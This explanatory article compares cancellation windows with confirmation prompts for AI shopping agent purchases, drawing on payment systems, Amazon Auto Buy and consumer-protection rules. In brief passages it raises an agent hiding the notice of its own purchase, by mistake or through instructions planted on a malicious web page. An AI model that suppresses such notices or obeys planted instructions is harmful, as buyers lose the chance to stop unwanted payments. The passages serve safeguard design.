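# Delay-and-cancel windows as an alternative to confirmation prompts for AI agent purchases

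## How a cancellation window differs from a confirmation prompt

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that looks for products and pays for them on a person's behalf. The person usually has to approve a purchase before the agent pays. In the process described in *AI shopping assistants*, a guide for retailers from the payments company Stripe, the shopper states a goal and some limits, the agent searches and shows what it found, and the agent pays only if the shopper approves. This request for approval is a blocking prompt, because it stops the purchase until the person says yes. With a delay-and-cancel window, the system instead notifies the person, waits a fixed time, and completes the purchase unless the person cancels. Software can apply either design to every order, or only to orders that a rule or risk score (a "flag") singles out.

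### One order, two designs

Suppose a woman asks her agent one afternoon to find a discontinued pump for her washing machine, for at most $200. At 11:40 p.m. the agent finds one for $180 at a shop she has never used, which triggers a flag. A blocking prompt would hold the purchase until she approves it, while a two-hour cancellation window would let it go through at 1:40 a.m. unless she cancels.

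| Time | Blocking prompt | Two-hour delay-and-cancel window |
|---|---|---|
| 11:41 p.m. | Her phone shows "Approve or reject?" | Her phone shows "Buying at 1:41 a.m. unless you cancel" |
| 11:42 p.m., if she is awake | One tap on "approve" and the agent pays | If she wants the pump she does nothing and waits; if not, she taps "cancel" |
| 1:41 a.m., if she is asleep | Nothing happens | The agent pays |
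| 7:00 a.m. | The request is still open, and she can approve it if the shop still has the pump | She finds an order confirmation, and the time for cancelling is over |

A confirmation prompt is faster for a buyer who is awake. She can buy her pump within a minute, while a cancellation window makes her wait two hours unless the system also gives her a "buy now" button. If she is asleep, the prompt leaves the order pending all night, which protects her if the shop is a fraud but means somebody else may take the last pump if it is genuine. With a window, the agent pays a fraudulent shop at 1:41 a.m. without anyone having looked at the order.

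A cancellation window and a confirmation prompt differ in their silence default, which is what the system does if nobody responds. A delay-and-cancel window lets the purchase go through, while a blocking prompt does not. The length of the wait is a separate setting. An eight-hour window that closes at 7:41 a.m. would give the user forty minutes over breakfast to look at the shop before the agent buys. Extending a prompt from two hours to eight gives the user longer to approve the purchase, but the agent still can't spend money without that approval.

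Cancellation windows treat silence as consent to avoid approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without checking after many similar prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's programming agent click "approve" so often that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of those commands are harmless, and the company published the figure to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, someone who has approved forty routine grocery orders is less likely to notice that the forty-first is odd. With a cancellation window, users need to respond only when something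 is wrong. But they may also stop reading the notices, and experiments are needed to test whether people veto more carefully than they approve.

### Four designs that look alike

In the strict form of the delay-and-cancel window, the agent holds a purchase and then proceeds with it. A hold is a delay before money leaves the payer's control. During the hold, the shop has no order or payment, so the buyer's software can cancel without asking anyone. But the shop hasn't reserved the pump either, so another customer may buy it during the two hours.

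A blocking prompt with a deadline holds a purchase and rejects it unless the person approves in time. Card payments already have such a prompt in 3-D Secure, in which the card's issuer asks the buyer to prove who they are. *Life of a Transaction*, part of the documentation for AP2, a protocol Google announced for agent payments, allows the issuer, the shop or any other party to require this kind of check. The payment cannot go ahead until the user completes it, so not responding has the same effect as refusing. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes of buying. The user either approves the exact checkout or approves a set of limits beforehand and lets the agent sign for anything within them. Neither mode includes a period in which the user can review the finished order and cancel it, so a developer who wants a cancellation window has to add one.

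A cancellable order is one that the agent places at once and the buyer can cancel free of charge until a cut-off. On the buyer's phone it looks the same as a hold, with the same message, clock and cancel button. But the shop already has the order, and may have set the item aside or started packing it. This secures the item but makes cancellation depend on the shop. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose a system for agent purchases in stablecoins, tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency. They point out that sellers compute refunds from their own rules, which rarely set a single flat period, and that cancellation fees for services vary with the notice the customer gives. An agent therefore has to read the seller's terms before relying on free cancellation.

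When a bank delays a payment to investigate it, the bank releases or refuses the money based on its own findings and does not treat the customer's silence as approval. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reported that banks would be able to do this on FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service. Such delays are useful against authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives victims into sending the money themselves. A cancel button does little for victims who are still deceived, because they want the payment to go through.

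### When a payment becomes final

How late a purchase can be cancelled depends on when the payment becomes final, meaning it can no longer be reversed without the recipient's cooperation. Card payments become final slowly because they go through several stages.

A card payment begins with authorisation. The shop sends the card details and the amount to the bank that issued the card, and that bank checks the account, approves the payment and blocks the sum. No money has moved yet. According to *Authorization vs Clearing vs Settlement*, documentation from the payment processor PaynetEasy, the block lasts up to 7 days on debit cards and 28 on credit cards, and the shop can cancel it free of charge during that time. The shop then claims the authorised amount, which is called capture. At Mastercard, according to Herbst-Murphy's *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (2013), shops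 stored their approved transactions in a batch and typically sent it to their own bank at least once a day. The network then cleared the transactions by sorting the records and working out what each bank owed. In settlement, the money moves in one net sum per bank, and Mastercard allows one to three days for this. One exception to this sequence was purchases with a PIN outside Europe, which combined authorisation and clearing in a single message and so left no gap between them for a cancellation.

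A cardholder can dispute a card payment even after it settles, through a chargeback. If the dispute succeeds, the card network takes the money from the shop's bank and credits the cardholder's bank. Herbst-Murphy lists grounds that include goods that never arrived, goods that were defective or not as described, and a shop that processed the same sale twice. Cardholders must first try to resolve the problem with the shop, they face time limits, and the shop can contest the claim. If the shop has gone out of business, its bank bears the loss. A card payment therefore becomes final only when the right to dispute it expires, which can be long after settlement.

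Even so, a chargeback is not a good substitute for a window. In the washing-machine case, suppose the pump arrives, works and matches its description, but the buyer would never have dealt with that shop. None of those grounds fits, so she might instead claim that she did not authorise the purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by a US law firm, notes that American law typically limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards, if the cardholder gives adequate notice. Whether an agent's purchase counts as unauthorised depends on the authority its user gave it, and the firm adds that courts have yet to apply the law of agency to autonomous AI systems. By cancelling at midnight, the buyer would avoid having to argue that a $180 purchase was unauthorised when she had told the agent to spend up to $200.

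Instant bank transfers have no gap between the promise to pay and the payment itself. *How Faster Payments work*, from the UK system's operator, Pay.UK, says that nobody can cancel a Faster Payment after sending it and that banks offer only a recovery procedure for mistakes. *Pay.UK’s work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025) covers more than 7.7 billion single immediate payments from January 2024 to September 2025. It reports that the receiving bank accepted or rejected every payment, under guidelines that allow 10 to 15 seconds at most, and rejected only 0.2%. In about 5% of cases the money reached the recipient's account later, but those payments were also irrevocable from the moment of acceptance. FedNow payments also complete within seconds, and the receiver can use the funds immediately, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The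 2025 Pay.UK paper explains part of the contrast with cards by noting that card scheme rules cover the whole payment from start to finish, while no single scheme governs a shop purchase by bank transfer.

Cryptocurrency payments take longer than that to become final, but far less time than card payments. An Ethereum block, the batch in which that network records transactions, becomes final after about 15 minutes. *Single slot finality* explains that altering it then would destroy at least a third of all the currency participants have pledged to secure the network. Bitcoin has no fixed moment of finality, but a reversal becomes less likely with each further block. According to The Block's *What is block finality and why does it matter?*, exchanges usually wait for three to six blocks, or up to an hour. These waits protect the recipient but give the sender no right to cancel, and no bank can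 reverse the payment.

Developers can restore the missing stages between a buyer's authorization and the seller's receipt of the money. Mohammadkhani and colleagues start from x402, a protocol with which an agent signs a stablecoin payment and receives a web resource in the same exchange. They argue that this suits buying a data query but not a hotel night or a plumber's visit, where the buyer may cancel and the seller should not have the money before delivering. Their proposal uses an escrow contract from Coinbase and Shopify that holds the buyer's money for a limited time. An operator then either captures the money for the seller or voids the charge. If the operator does neither before the time expires, the buyer can reclaim the money without the operator's help. The three authors work for XDC AI, which would be the operator, and they have not yet measured a working deployment.

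### What a window needs

A cancellation window protects the buyer only if a notice arrives, whoever receives it can judge the purchase, the cancel function works, and the payment is not yet final.

Someone has to see the notice while there is still time to cancel. If a message reaches a silenced phone at 11:41 p.m. and the window closes at 1:41 a.m., the user may well not see it in time. In Stripe's sequence, the message with the order number and receipt comes after payment, so it cannot serve as the notice either. An agent that manages its user's inbox could also archive the warning about its own purchase, by mistake or because of instructions on a malicious web page. AP2 requires the screen on which the user gives consent to run on deterministic code, with no language model in between, and the same rule would suit cancellations.

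The watcher is the person or program that receives the notice and can cancel the order. A notice that reads "Order for $180 pending" gives the watcher almost no basis for deciding whether to cancel. If it also included the shop's name, the reason for the flag and the original instruction, the buyer could see in a few seconds whether something was wrong. A program could monitor orders while the buyer sleeps, but it helps only if it has information the shopping agent lacked, such as how long the shop has existed. A second copy of the same model, reading the same web page, may well make the same mistake.

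Cancel paths fail in less obvious ways, because stopping the agent does not necessarily stop the payment. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. Pausing the agent prevents new requests, but the old one may still be queued at the payment provider and go through minutes later, or it may have already gone through and only the reply was lost. Paper money orders and cheques have the same weakness. *ActWithin* (2026) cites a case from an audit of the City University of New York in which the recipient of a replaced cheque cashed the original before the stop was in place, and the university never recovered the $544 duplicate payment.

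Cancelling also takes time, which shortens the usable window. In a worked example in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a blockchain holds an agent's $50,000 trade for 64 blocks, and an order revoking the agent's authority needs about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner revokes after 5 blocks, the revocation is final at block 25 and the trade fails. If she revokes after 50, it becomes final at block 70, six blocks after the trade was free to proceed. Her real deadline is therefore about block 44, even if her screen still shows time remaining. Mohammadkhani and colleagues build a margin for this delay into their escrow by adding up the time to send an instruction, the time for a block to include it, the time to finality and any drift between clocks. A shopping agent's cancel button needs a similar margin and should disappear once it can no longer stop the purchase.

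The timing of the window depends on the payment method. With a card, it can come before authorisation, or between authorisation and capture if the shop agrees to wait, and a chargeback remains as a fallback for some errors. With Faster Payments, FedNow or a plain stablecoin transfer, the window has to close before the agent sends the payment. Once a Faster Payment has gone, a cancel button can only start a request for the money back.

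## Amazon Auto Buy: automatic orders with 24 hours to cancel

Amazon's Auto Buy feature, available to American customers since late 2025, orders a product when its price falls to a target the customer has set, then gives the customer 24 hours to cancel. The customer authorizes the purchase by setting the target, possibly months earlier, and doesn't approve the order again when Amazon places it.

### From target price to order

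Suppose a man wants headphones that cost $100 but will pay only $75. He opens the product page in Amazon's app and tells the shopping assistant to buy them for $75. According to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, which tested the feature shortly before Black Friday 2025, the assistant then prompts him to confirm the price and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy".

Amazon then checks the price every 30 minutes, so it could miss a discount that lasts only ten. If the headphones drop to $75 at 2:10 a.m., the next check might come at 2:30 a.m., when Amazon places the order using his default card and address and notifies him. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* says users then have 24 hours to cancel, so he has until 2:30 a.m. the next day. The buyer of the washing-machine pump could sleep through her two-hour window, but a 24-hour window includes a full day's waking hours whenever it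 starts.

Amazon limits Auto Buy to members of Prime, its paid subscription, and keeps each request active for six months unless the customer cancels it. Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026), in *Amazon*, a post on the bargain forum Slickdeals, reports that Auto Buy buys one unit per item, allows each customer one active request per item and 200 in total, and doesn't apply coupons or promotional discounts. An automatic order can therefore cost more than the same item bought manually.

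The assistant was called Rufus when Auto Buy launched. On 13 May 2026, Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping and, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), made it available to US customers without a Prime membership. A week later, Volvoikar (2026) wrote in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* that Auto Buy still required Prime and still covered only items "fulfilled by Amazon", meaning those shipped from an Amazon warehouse.

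### Whether Amazon delays the parcel

Amazon places the Auto Buy order first, then gives the customer 24 hours to cancel it. It is less clear whether Amazon waits those 24 hours before shipping the parcel.

The best evidence that it does is the fine print Modern Retail found in the app, which gave users "24 hours to cancel before it ships". Read literally, this means the order doesn't ship for the first 24 hours. Volvoikar also reports that, according to Amazon's Auto Buy FAQ, customers can always cancel within that time.

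Amazon's US help page *Cancel Items and Orders* gives a different general rule. Customers can cancel items that Amazon ships only until those items enter the shipping process. After that, they have to refuse the parcel or return it. The page lists no exception for Auto Buy, but a general help page might leave out a special case.

Normal warehouse processing could cover much of the 24-hour cancellation window without a special hold. For Buy with Prime, a service in which Amazon ships orders placed on other shops' websites, Amazon tells sellers that dispatch typically takes 12 to 24 hours after it receives the request. If Auto Buy orders moved at the same speed without a hold, many would ship before the window closed. To keep its promise, Amazon would have to delay the parcel, recall it, or treat a late cancellation as a free return. A customer could test whether Amazon holds these orders by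 setting a target just below the current price of an item with same-day delivery and seeing when it ships.

The difference matters most to someone who notices the order late. If the man sees the notice after twenty hours and the parcel is still in the warehouse, he can cancel and it stays there. If the parcel has left, he may have to wait for it and send it back. According to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders* for UK customers, they can still stop a parcel on its way if Amazon, not an outside carrier, is delivering it.

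Amazon has a commercial reason to place the order before the cancellation window starts. Auto Buy is meant to catch brief discounts, which would often end during a 24-hour hold. Ordering immediately locks in the price and secures the item, while the customer can still cancel.

### What a day to cancel can catch

The cancellation window suits purchases that made sense when the customer set them up but no longer do. Modern Retail gives the example of garden tools that a shopper put on watch months ago and forgot about. By the time Amazon orders them, the shopper may have bought a set elsewhere or moved to a flat. Amazon's software would not necessarily detect either change, but the notice gives the shopper a chance to cancel.

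It can also catch a misunderstanding about the product. The Slickdeals post advises users who aren't looking at a product page to be specific, since the assistant has to work out which item they mean from their description. If the assistant picked the wrong headphones, a notice showing the exact model and price would reveal the mistake.

A badly chosen target price is harder to catch, because the order matches what the customer asked for. Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Launches Auto Buy Feature (Auto Buy When Item Hits Set Price)* raises the concern that sellers could lower a price in small steps until it triggers the highest standing orders. If customers had set targets of $75, $70 and $65, the seller could stop at $75 and never offer the lower prices. The post gives no evidence that sellers do this, and they would need some idea of what the targets are. But a cancellation window would not help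 much against this tactic, because a customer who asked for $75 and paid $75 has no reason to cancel.

Sales also tend to trigger many requests at once. A customer with 60 requests might receive one notice in October and then 25 on Black Friday, when all 25 would have to be canceled by Saturday. The limit of one unit per item keeps each mistake small, but 25 orders at $40 come to $1,000. A total budget, or a single list of the day's orders with a cancel button beside each, would protect this customer better than 25 separate messages.

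Amazon says that customers save an average of 20% per Auto Buy purchase, but that figure doesn't show how many cancelled, or how many kept something they no longer wanted because returning it was a nuisance. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, according to Axios, but that counts users of the whole assistant, not just Auto Buy. A cancellation rate would be hard to interpret alone, because a low one could mean that people wanted their orders or that they ignored the notices. Return rates would help distinguish the two. If customers returned Auto Buy items much more often than similar items they had bought by hand, the cancellation window would be failing to stop unwanted purchases.

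### From automatic refills to agents that ask

Amazon was placing orders without a person at the checkout long before Auto Buy. Dash Replenishment, announced in 2015, let appliances reorder their own supplies. A printer's owner chose a cartridge during set-up, and Amazon ordered it when the printer estimated that ink was low. Amazon notified the owner, who could cancel before dispatch. Because orders depended on sensor readings, a faulty sensor could trigger the same unwanted order repeatedly, whereas Auto Buy is limited to one unit. Amazon's Dash Buttons, small branded buttons that each reordered one product, prevented repeat orders by default by ignoring further presses until the first order had arrived.

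A later Alexa feature notified customers before a deal instead of after an order. Amazon said it gave them up to 24 hours' notice that an item on their wish list or in their cart would go on sale, and they could then tell Alexa to buy it. Customers who missed that notice lost the discount, but if they miss an Auto Buy notice, the order goes through.

Amazon still asks for approval before ordering in other parts of the same assistant. With Scheduled Actions, a customer can request healthy snacks for the children each month. Amazon says the assistant researches products and adds them to the cart for the customer to review and buy. Volvoikar prefers this to Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older subscription service, which ships automatically and sometimes sends things people don't need. Buy for Me, which purchases from other companies' websites, also required the shopper's final approval when Modern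 Retail described it.

These choices follow a sensible pattern, whether or not Amazon planned it. In Auto Buy, the customer picks the exact product and the highest price, and Amazon can stop the order because the item is in its warehouse. In Scheduled Actions, the assistant may choose the product, so the customer has more to check. In Buy for Me, another shop controls the order, and Amazon can't promise that the shop will accept a cancellation.

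The automatic checkout that Google announced in November 2025 did almost the same task but required the shopper's confirmation. As on Amazon, a shopper could track a product and set a budget. When the price fell, Google sent an alert and bought the item only after the shopper confirmed the purchase and shipping details, so the deal could expire while the shopper was asleep. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in ChatGPT in September 2025, also required the shopper to confirm the order before paying. Both companies sent orders to outside merchants, so neither could guarantee 24 hours of free cancellation on its own.

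Google's AP2 sets no period for reviewing an agent's order, though its first version, from 2025, came close by letting the user's signed instruction carry an expiry date and require that the goods be refundable. An agent could use the refund requirement to avoid non-returnable items, but "refundable" could mean a free cancellation the same day or a return a month later at the buyer's expense. To support a cancellation window, the protocol would also need to record the deadline, the cost of cancelling, who must receive the notice, and which system stops the order. Auto Buy doesn't need a shared format for these terms because Amazon handles the whole process.

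### How a shop can build its own window

A shop can create a similar window by delaying capture and dispatch. It has the buyer's bank authorise the $75 but doesn't yet collect the money. It reserves the headphones, marks the order "waiting", and sends the notice. If the buyer cancels, the shop releases the authorisation and returns the headphones to stock. If the deadline passes, the shop captures the payment and sends the order to the warehouse. The card holds described earlier last for days, so a 24-hour wait normally fits within them.

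Delaying only shipment or only payment capture causes problems when the buyer cancels. If the shop ships at once but hasn't captured the payment, it is left unpaid for a parcel already in transit. If it captures the payment at once but delays shipment, it has to refund the buyer, and Amazon's British help page allows five to seven business days for refunds on cancelled orders.

Cancelling an order must also stop the warehouse from shipping it. Amazon's instructions for merchants who use Buy with Prime with Shopify, which provides software for online shops, describe a case where it doesn't. A fraud-detection app flags an order as high-risk, which triggers an automatic rule to reject it, but Amazon still receives the order and prepares to ship it. Unless the merchant notices and requests the cancellation by hand before dispatch, the parcel ships, even if the flag was right and the rule worked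 as written.

Amazon has also tried a cancellation window for orders that independent sellers ship themselves. Amazon told sellers that its Buyer Auto-Cancellation Window cancels an order automatically if the buyer requests it within the set time. Bonnett reports in *Amazon Fulfillment by Merchant Auto-Cancellation Feature*, a 2024 help article for sellers, that they could choose any period from 30 minutes to 72 hours but could not opt out. Amazon does not count these cancellations against a seller's performance record, so sellers have one less reason to discourage them. In the UK, according to Amazon's *Order cancellations*, buyers have 30 minutes to cancel directly, after which they can only ask the seller to cancel.

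Buyers may not get the full chosen period to cancel. In the Amazon seller forum discussion *Does anyone use the Buyer Auto-Cancellation Window?*, an Amazon moderator explained that the buyer can no longer cancel once the seller confirms shipment. If a seller with a two-hour window confirms after one hour, the buyer loses the second hour. To give buyers the full time, the seller has to wait before shipping.

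Delays can cause problems for sellers, as one seller of customised goods pointed out when Amazon introduced the feature. This seller starts work on orders as soon as they arrive and has to finish before a 2 p.m. cut-off for same-day handling. A 30-minute delay pushes an order from 1:15 to 1:45, which may be too late to make the item that day. If the seller starts without waiting and the buyer cancels, the seller is left with a mug personalised for someone else.

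For ordinary goods, the main costs of a delay are stock and price. Suppose a shop sells 100 pairs of headphones a day and delays each order by 24 hours. It will hold about 100 pairs that it has sold but cannot yet ship. If five buyers in a hundred cancel, those five pairs go back on sale up to a day late. This hardly matters in an ordinary week, but on the last day of a Christmas sale, the shop may have turned away five other customers and will have to sell the headphones in January. The shop can reduce this cost by delaying only flagged orders.

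The shop bears the price risk because it has promised the headphones at $75 while the buyer can still cancel. If the price drops to $65 overnight, the buyer can cancel and order again, and the shop loses $10. If it rises to $100, the buyer still pays $75. In effect, the shop has given the buyer a free option, which costs the shop little on printer paper but a lot on goods whose prices change by the hour.

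### Goods that cannot wait

Some goods are delivered too quickly for a cancellation window after the order to be useful. A gift-card code is the clearest example, because a buyer can copy it as soon as it appears on the screen and still have it after a refund. The shop could delay sending the code, but most people who buy one want it immediately. Amazon's *Cancel an Order* excludes digital purchases such as Kindle and Prime Video from cancellation in the shopping app.

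A cancellation window also works poorly for a concert ticket bought at 6 p.m. for an 8 p.m. show. With 24 hours to cancel, the buyer could attend the show and ask for a refund the next afternoon. Even a one-hour window could leave the venue only an hour to resell the seat. For such purchases, the agent should ask before paying, or the user should set a tight limit in advance and accept that the order can't be canceled.

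Air tickets show that a product with a fixed expiry date can still be sold with a delay or cancellation window. An empty seat is worthless after take-off, and fares can change several times a day. Yet a US Department of Transportation rule, adopted in 2011 and still in force in 2025, requires airlines to give customers 24 hours to reconsider if they book at least seven days before departure. An airline can either hold the seat at the quoted fare without payment for 24 hours, or take the payment and refund it in full if the customer cancels in that time. The first option defaults to rejection, because the reservation lapses unless the customer pays. The second is a cancellable order like Auto Buy.

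The seven-day condition makes the rule workable because an airline still has at least six days to resell the seat if a traveller cancels at the end of the 24-hour window. An agent could handle hotel rooms or theatre tickets in the same way, using a cancellation window when the date is weeks away and asking for approval when it is the next day. It would also have to check who is selling a flight. The federal rule binds airlines, not online travel agencies, so the same seat may come with different cancellation terms on another website.

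### Notices that nobody reads

A 24-hour window doesn't protect customers who miss the notice, and thieves can easily make them miss it by email bombing. The thief signs the victim's address up to hundreds or thousands of mailing lists, then uses a stolen card or account to place an order while welcome messages flood the inbox. The order notice is buried among them, and the parcel may have shipped by the time the victim finds it.

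Auto Buy ships to the default address, which makes simple theft less attractive because the headphones go to the victim. But a thief who has taken over the account could change that address first. A shop can reduce this risk by requiring fresh approval after any change of address and by sending order notices through its app as well as by email. It should also keep every order visible in the account, so that a victim who distrusts the inbox can check there.

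An inbox-managing agent like the one described earlier can hide a notice even when no fraudster is involved. Suppose a user tells an assistant to archive receipts and delivery updates, and a second agent buys a $300 coffee machine. The notice looks like a receipt, so the assistant archives it. The payment service would record the notice as delivered, but the user would never have seen it.

The notice should go somewhere the buying agent cannot alter it, such as the bank's app or a text message, and the customer should be able to cancel from there. Blocking the agent from deleting email is not enough, because it can still hide the notice by archiving it or marking it as read. Amazon's assistant can place an order and help the customer cancel it, which is convenient when it has interpreted the request correctly. If it has confused two products, its description of the order may be wrong too,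 so the customer needs the shop's order record, which shows the actual item and price.

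## Consumer rules under which silence means yes

Amazon's published figures for Auto Buy don't include how many customers cancel. Consumer law offers some older evidence, because several rules in the United States and India let a sale or payment go ahead unless the customer objects in time. American regulators call the most common form a negative option. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), defines a negative option in its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) as any sales term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance of an offer.

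### Book clubs and ten days to refuse

In a book-of-the-month club, the seller picks a title, tells members it is coming, then ships it and bills them unless they refuse. The FTC has regulated these "prenotification plans" since 1973, and its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) contains the current text of the rule. Before each shipment, the seller must send members an announcement that identifies the item, along with a form for refusing it. Members must have at least ten days to mail the form.

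Suppose a book club mails an announcement on 1 March and wants refusals back by 21 March. If the announcement takes twelve days to arrive, the member has eight days left. The club must then accept the book back for full credit and pay the return postage. It must do the same if a refusal arrives after the deadline but was postmarked at least three days before it.

The ten days therefore start when the member receives the notice, and the seller pays if it comes late. A software window would more naturally start when the server sends the message. If a shopper's phone was off for 20 of Auto Buy's 24 hours, a rule like the book-club rule would give her more time or a free return.

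The rule also bars the seller from shipping a substitute without the member's express consent. Under a similar rule for agents, the user's silence would count as consent only to the item in the notice. If the washing-machine pump sold out during the window and the agent found a similar one, it would have to ask before buying it.

Book clubs rely more on silence than Auto Buy does, because the seller chooses the product. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that only 25 sellers were still subject to the rule. There is also no good refusal rate to take from book clubs. In March 2026, the FTC was still asking the public how many negative-option enrolments people cancel each year, how often they try to cancel and fail, and how much they spend on programmes they never use.

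### India's mix of window and prompt

India uses a cancellation window for small recurring payments and a blocking prompt for large ones. A customer who subscribes to a streaming service can give an e-mandate, a standing permission to charge a card or debit an account through UPI, the country's instant payment system. The bank or card issuer must notify her at least 24 hours before each charge, and the payment goes through unless she opts out.

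According to *RBI issues fresh guidelines for digital payments* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India requires additional authentication from the customer for recurring payments over 15,000 rupees (less than $200). The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The customer must also authenticate the first payment under any mandate, whatever its size, and any change to the mandate.

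A parent who ignores her phone for a week would therefore pay a 14,000-rupee school bill but miss a 16,000-rupee one. The higher limit for insurance makes sense because a missed premium can end the cover.

Screening by amount is crude because it stops large bills that customers expect and lets through small ones that they don't. Customers can set their own maximum for bills that vary, which helps somewhat. If a household's electricity usually costs 2,000 rupees, a cap of 3,000 would keep a mistaken bill for 9,000 outside the mandate. But limits set elsewhere, such as on the card itself, don't apply to these payments. Below 15,000 rupees, the customer's only protections are the notice and the mandate's own terms.

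For AI agents, the rule about first payments matters more than the amounts. An e-mandate covers one company that the customer has already approved, whereas a shopping agent may use a different shop every time. Under the Indian approach, an agent could reorder printer ink from the usual supplier if the user didn't object, but it would have to ask before buying the pump from a shop the user had never bought from. The agent would also need a daily spending limit, since it could otherwise split a 30,000-rupee purchase into two payments of 15,000 without triggering the prompt.

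### Thirty minutes to stop a remittance

The clearest count of cancellations comes from remittances, which here means money that people in the United States send abroad. Since October 2013, senders have been able to cancel a remittance within 30 minutes of paying, unless the recipient has already collected the money or the provider has deposited it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, reviewed how this and related protections were working in its *Remittance Rule Assessment Report*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB releases assessment report on Remittance Rule* (2018) reports the review's finding that senders cancelled between 0.3% and 4.5% of transfers.

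The top of that range is fifteen times the bottom, so it supports little beyond the claim that senders rarely cancel. Even a low rate can mean many cancellations, though. The law firm Orrick (2018) reports ongoing compliance costs of $19 million to $102 million a year, and Consumer Finance Monitor puts them at $0.07 to $0.37 per transfer. Dividing the annual costs by the costs per transfer gives about 270 million transfers a year. If the cancellation rates held across the whole market, senders would have cancelled roughly 800,000 to 12 million of them.

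Those costs cover the entire remittance rule, including price disclosures and error handling, so the right to cancel must have cost less than 37 cents a transfer on these estimates. Providers also spent between $86 million and $92 million setting up their systems. The $92 million figure comes from a CFPB industry survey that had a poor response. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, says 69 providers answered, including only 17 of the 200 credit unions the CFPB contacted, though those 17 handled 48% of credit unions' transfers.

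About 70% of the cancellations made within five hours came in the first 30 minutes. This may be because people notice a wrong name or amount soon after paying, or because the legal right to cancel expires after 30 minutes. Only some providers allow longer, so cancellations would cluster in that period even if many people noticed their mistakes later. The figure also excludes anyone who discovered the error the next morning, since it covers only the first five hours.

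A remittance sender has also just typed in the amount and recipient, so she is thinking about the payment when her 30 minutes begin. Half an hour might be enough for her to catch a typing error. The user of a shopping agent may be asleep or at work when the agent places an order, so half an hour might be far too short for the user to learn that the order exists.

Some banks and credit unions responded to the rule's right to cancel by waiting before they sent the money. This made refunds easier, because they could return money they still had instead of trying to recover it from abroad. The CFPB could not tell how common this was.

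### Three days after a doorstep sale

The FTC's cooling-off rule, *16 CFR Part 429*, gives customers three business days to cancel door-to-door purchases of more than $25. Lawmakers were worried about high-pressure selling. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, collects testimony from the hearings, in which witnesses described salesmen who stayed until the customer gave in. Customers can walk out of a store more easily than they can leave their own homes. The three days let them compare prices and reconsider after the salesman has left.

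Cooling-off laws also cover gym memberships, dance lessons and some loans secured on a home. Few buyers use the right to cancel, according to sellers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) describes a survey of businesses that have to offer cooling-off periods, conducted by Sovern, a law professor at St. John's University in New York. He analysed responses from 155 businesses. More than two-thirds said that customers never or almost never cancelled, and only five said they lost more than 10% of their customers this way.

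Sellers were more likely to report cancellations if they told buyers about the right to cancel as well as giving written notice. Of these sellers, 27% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 53% of those who gave only written notice. Businesses that gave both kinds of notice in person were more than twice as likely to report that over 1% of customers cancelled.

These results are suggestive, but Sovern asked sellers, not buyers, and sellers may not count the buyers who change their minds or may be inclined to remember too few. Sellers also chose whether to mention the right aloud. Those who did may have sold different products or attracted customers who were less certain about buying, so the spoken notice may not explain the whole gap between 53% and 27%.

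Sovern concludes that written notices have little or no value to consumers, and he cites studies from the 1960s and 1980s with similar findings. He recommends requiring spoken notice as well, although he doubts that even this would lead to enough cancellations to deter bad selling. A push notification from a shopping agent is closer to written notice, so a phone call might be worth testing for expensive orders.

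### What a low cancellation rate means

As with Auto Buy, these low rates could mean that most people wanted what they bought or that they missed the notice. Even people who see the notice may put off cancelling until the deadline has passed. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern raises the further possibility that sellers offer better deals because they know buyers can back out, in which case the right would protect people who never use it.

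Leaving aside cancellations made by mistake, the cancellation rate is the product of two unknowns:

cancellation rate = share of purchases that are unwanted × share of unwanted purchases that buyers cancel

A company that reports a 1% cancellation rate may have a window that stops most unwanted orders or very few of them. If buyers cancel 10 orders out of 1,000, they may have missed 2 other unwanted orders or 190.

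The most informative test would randomly assign similar orders to either a cancellation window, where silence means yes, or a confirmation prompt, where silence means no. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 orders to each. Buyers cancel 10 of the orders with a window. Of the orders with a prompt, they approve 900, reject 40 and leave 60 unanswered. The difference between 40 and 10 suggests that the window let through about 30 orders that buyers would have refused if asked. The company would have to ask about the 60 unanswered prompts separately, because some of those buyers wanted the goods and missed the message. It should also check some of the 900 approvals, since people can approve orders carelessly.

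A second experiment could keep the window the same and vary only the notice, which would repeat Sovern's comparison without letting sellers choose their own group. If a clearer notice doubled cancellations, that would show that some customers would have used their right to cancel but hadn't learned of it from the old notice. The experiment should also record who opened the notice, because a 1% cancellation rate is more reassuring if 90% of customers opened it than if 5% did.

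Returns and unused goods can reveal mistakes that nobody cancelled, although people may keep an unwanted $12 item because sending it back isn't worth the trouble. A buyer may not bother to cancel for the same reason, even after reading the notice and realising that she doesn't need the item. That is reasonable for one order but gets expensive if an agent places several a week.

Testing whether the right to cancel improves sellers' behaviour would require comparing sellers who are subject to it with sellers who are not. State officials told the FTC in the 1970s that complaints had fallen sharply after their states adopted cooling-off laws, but Sovern finds the historical record on this unclear.

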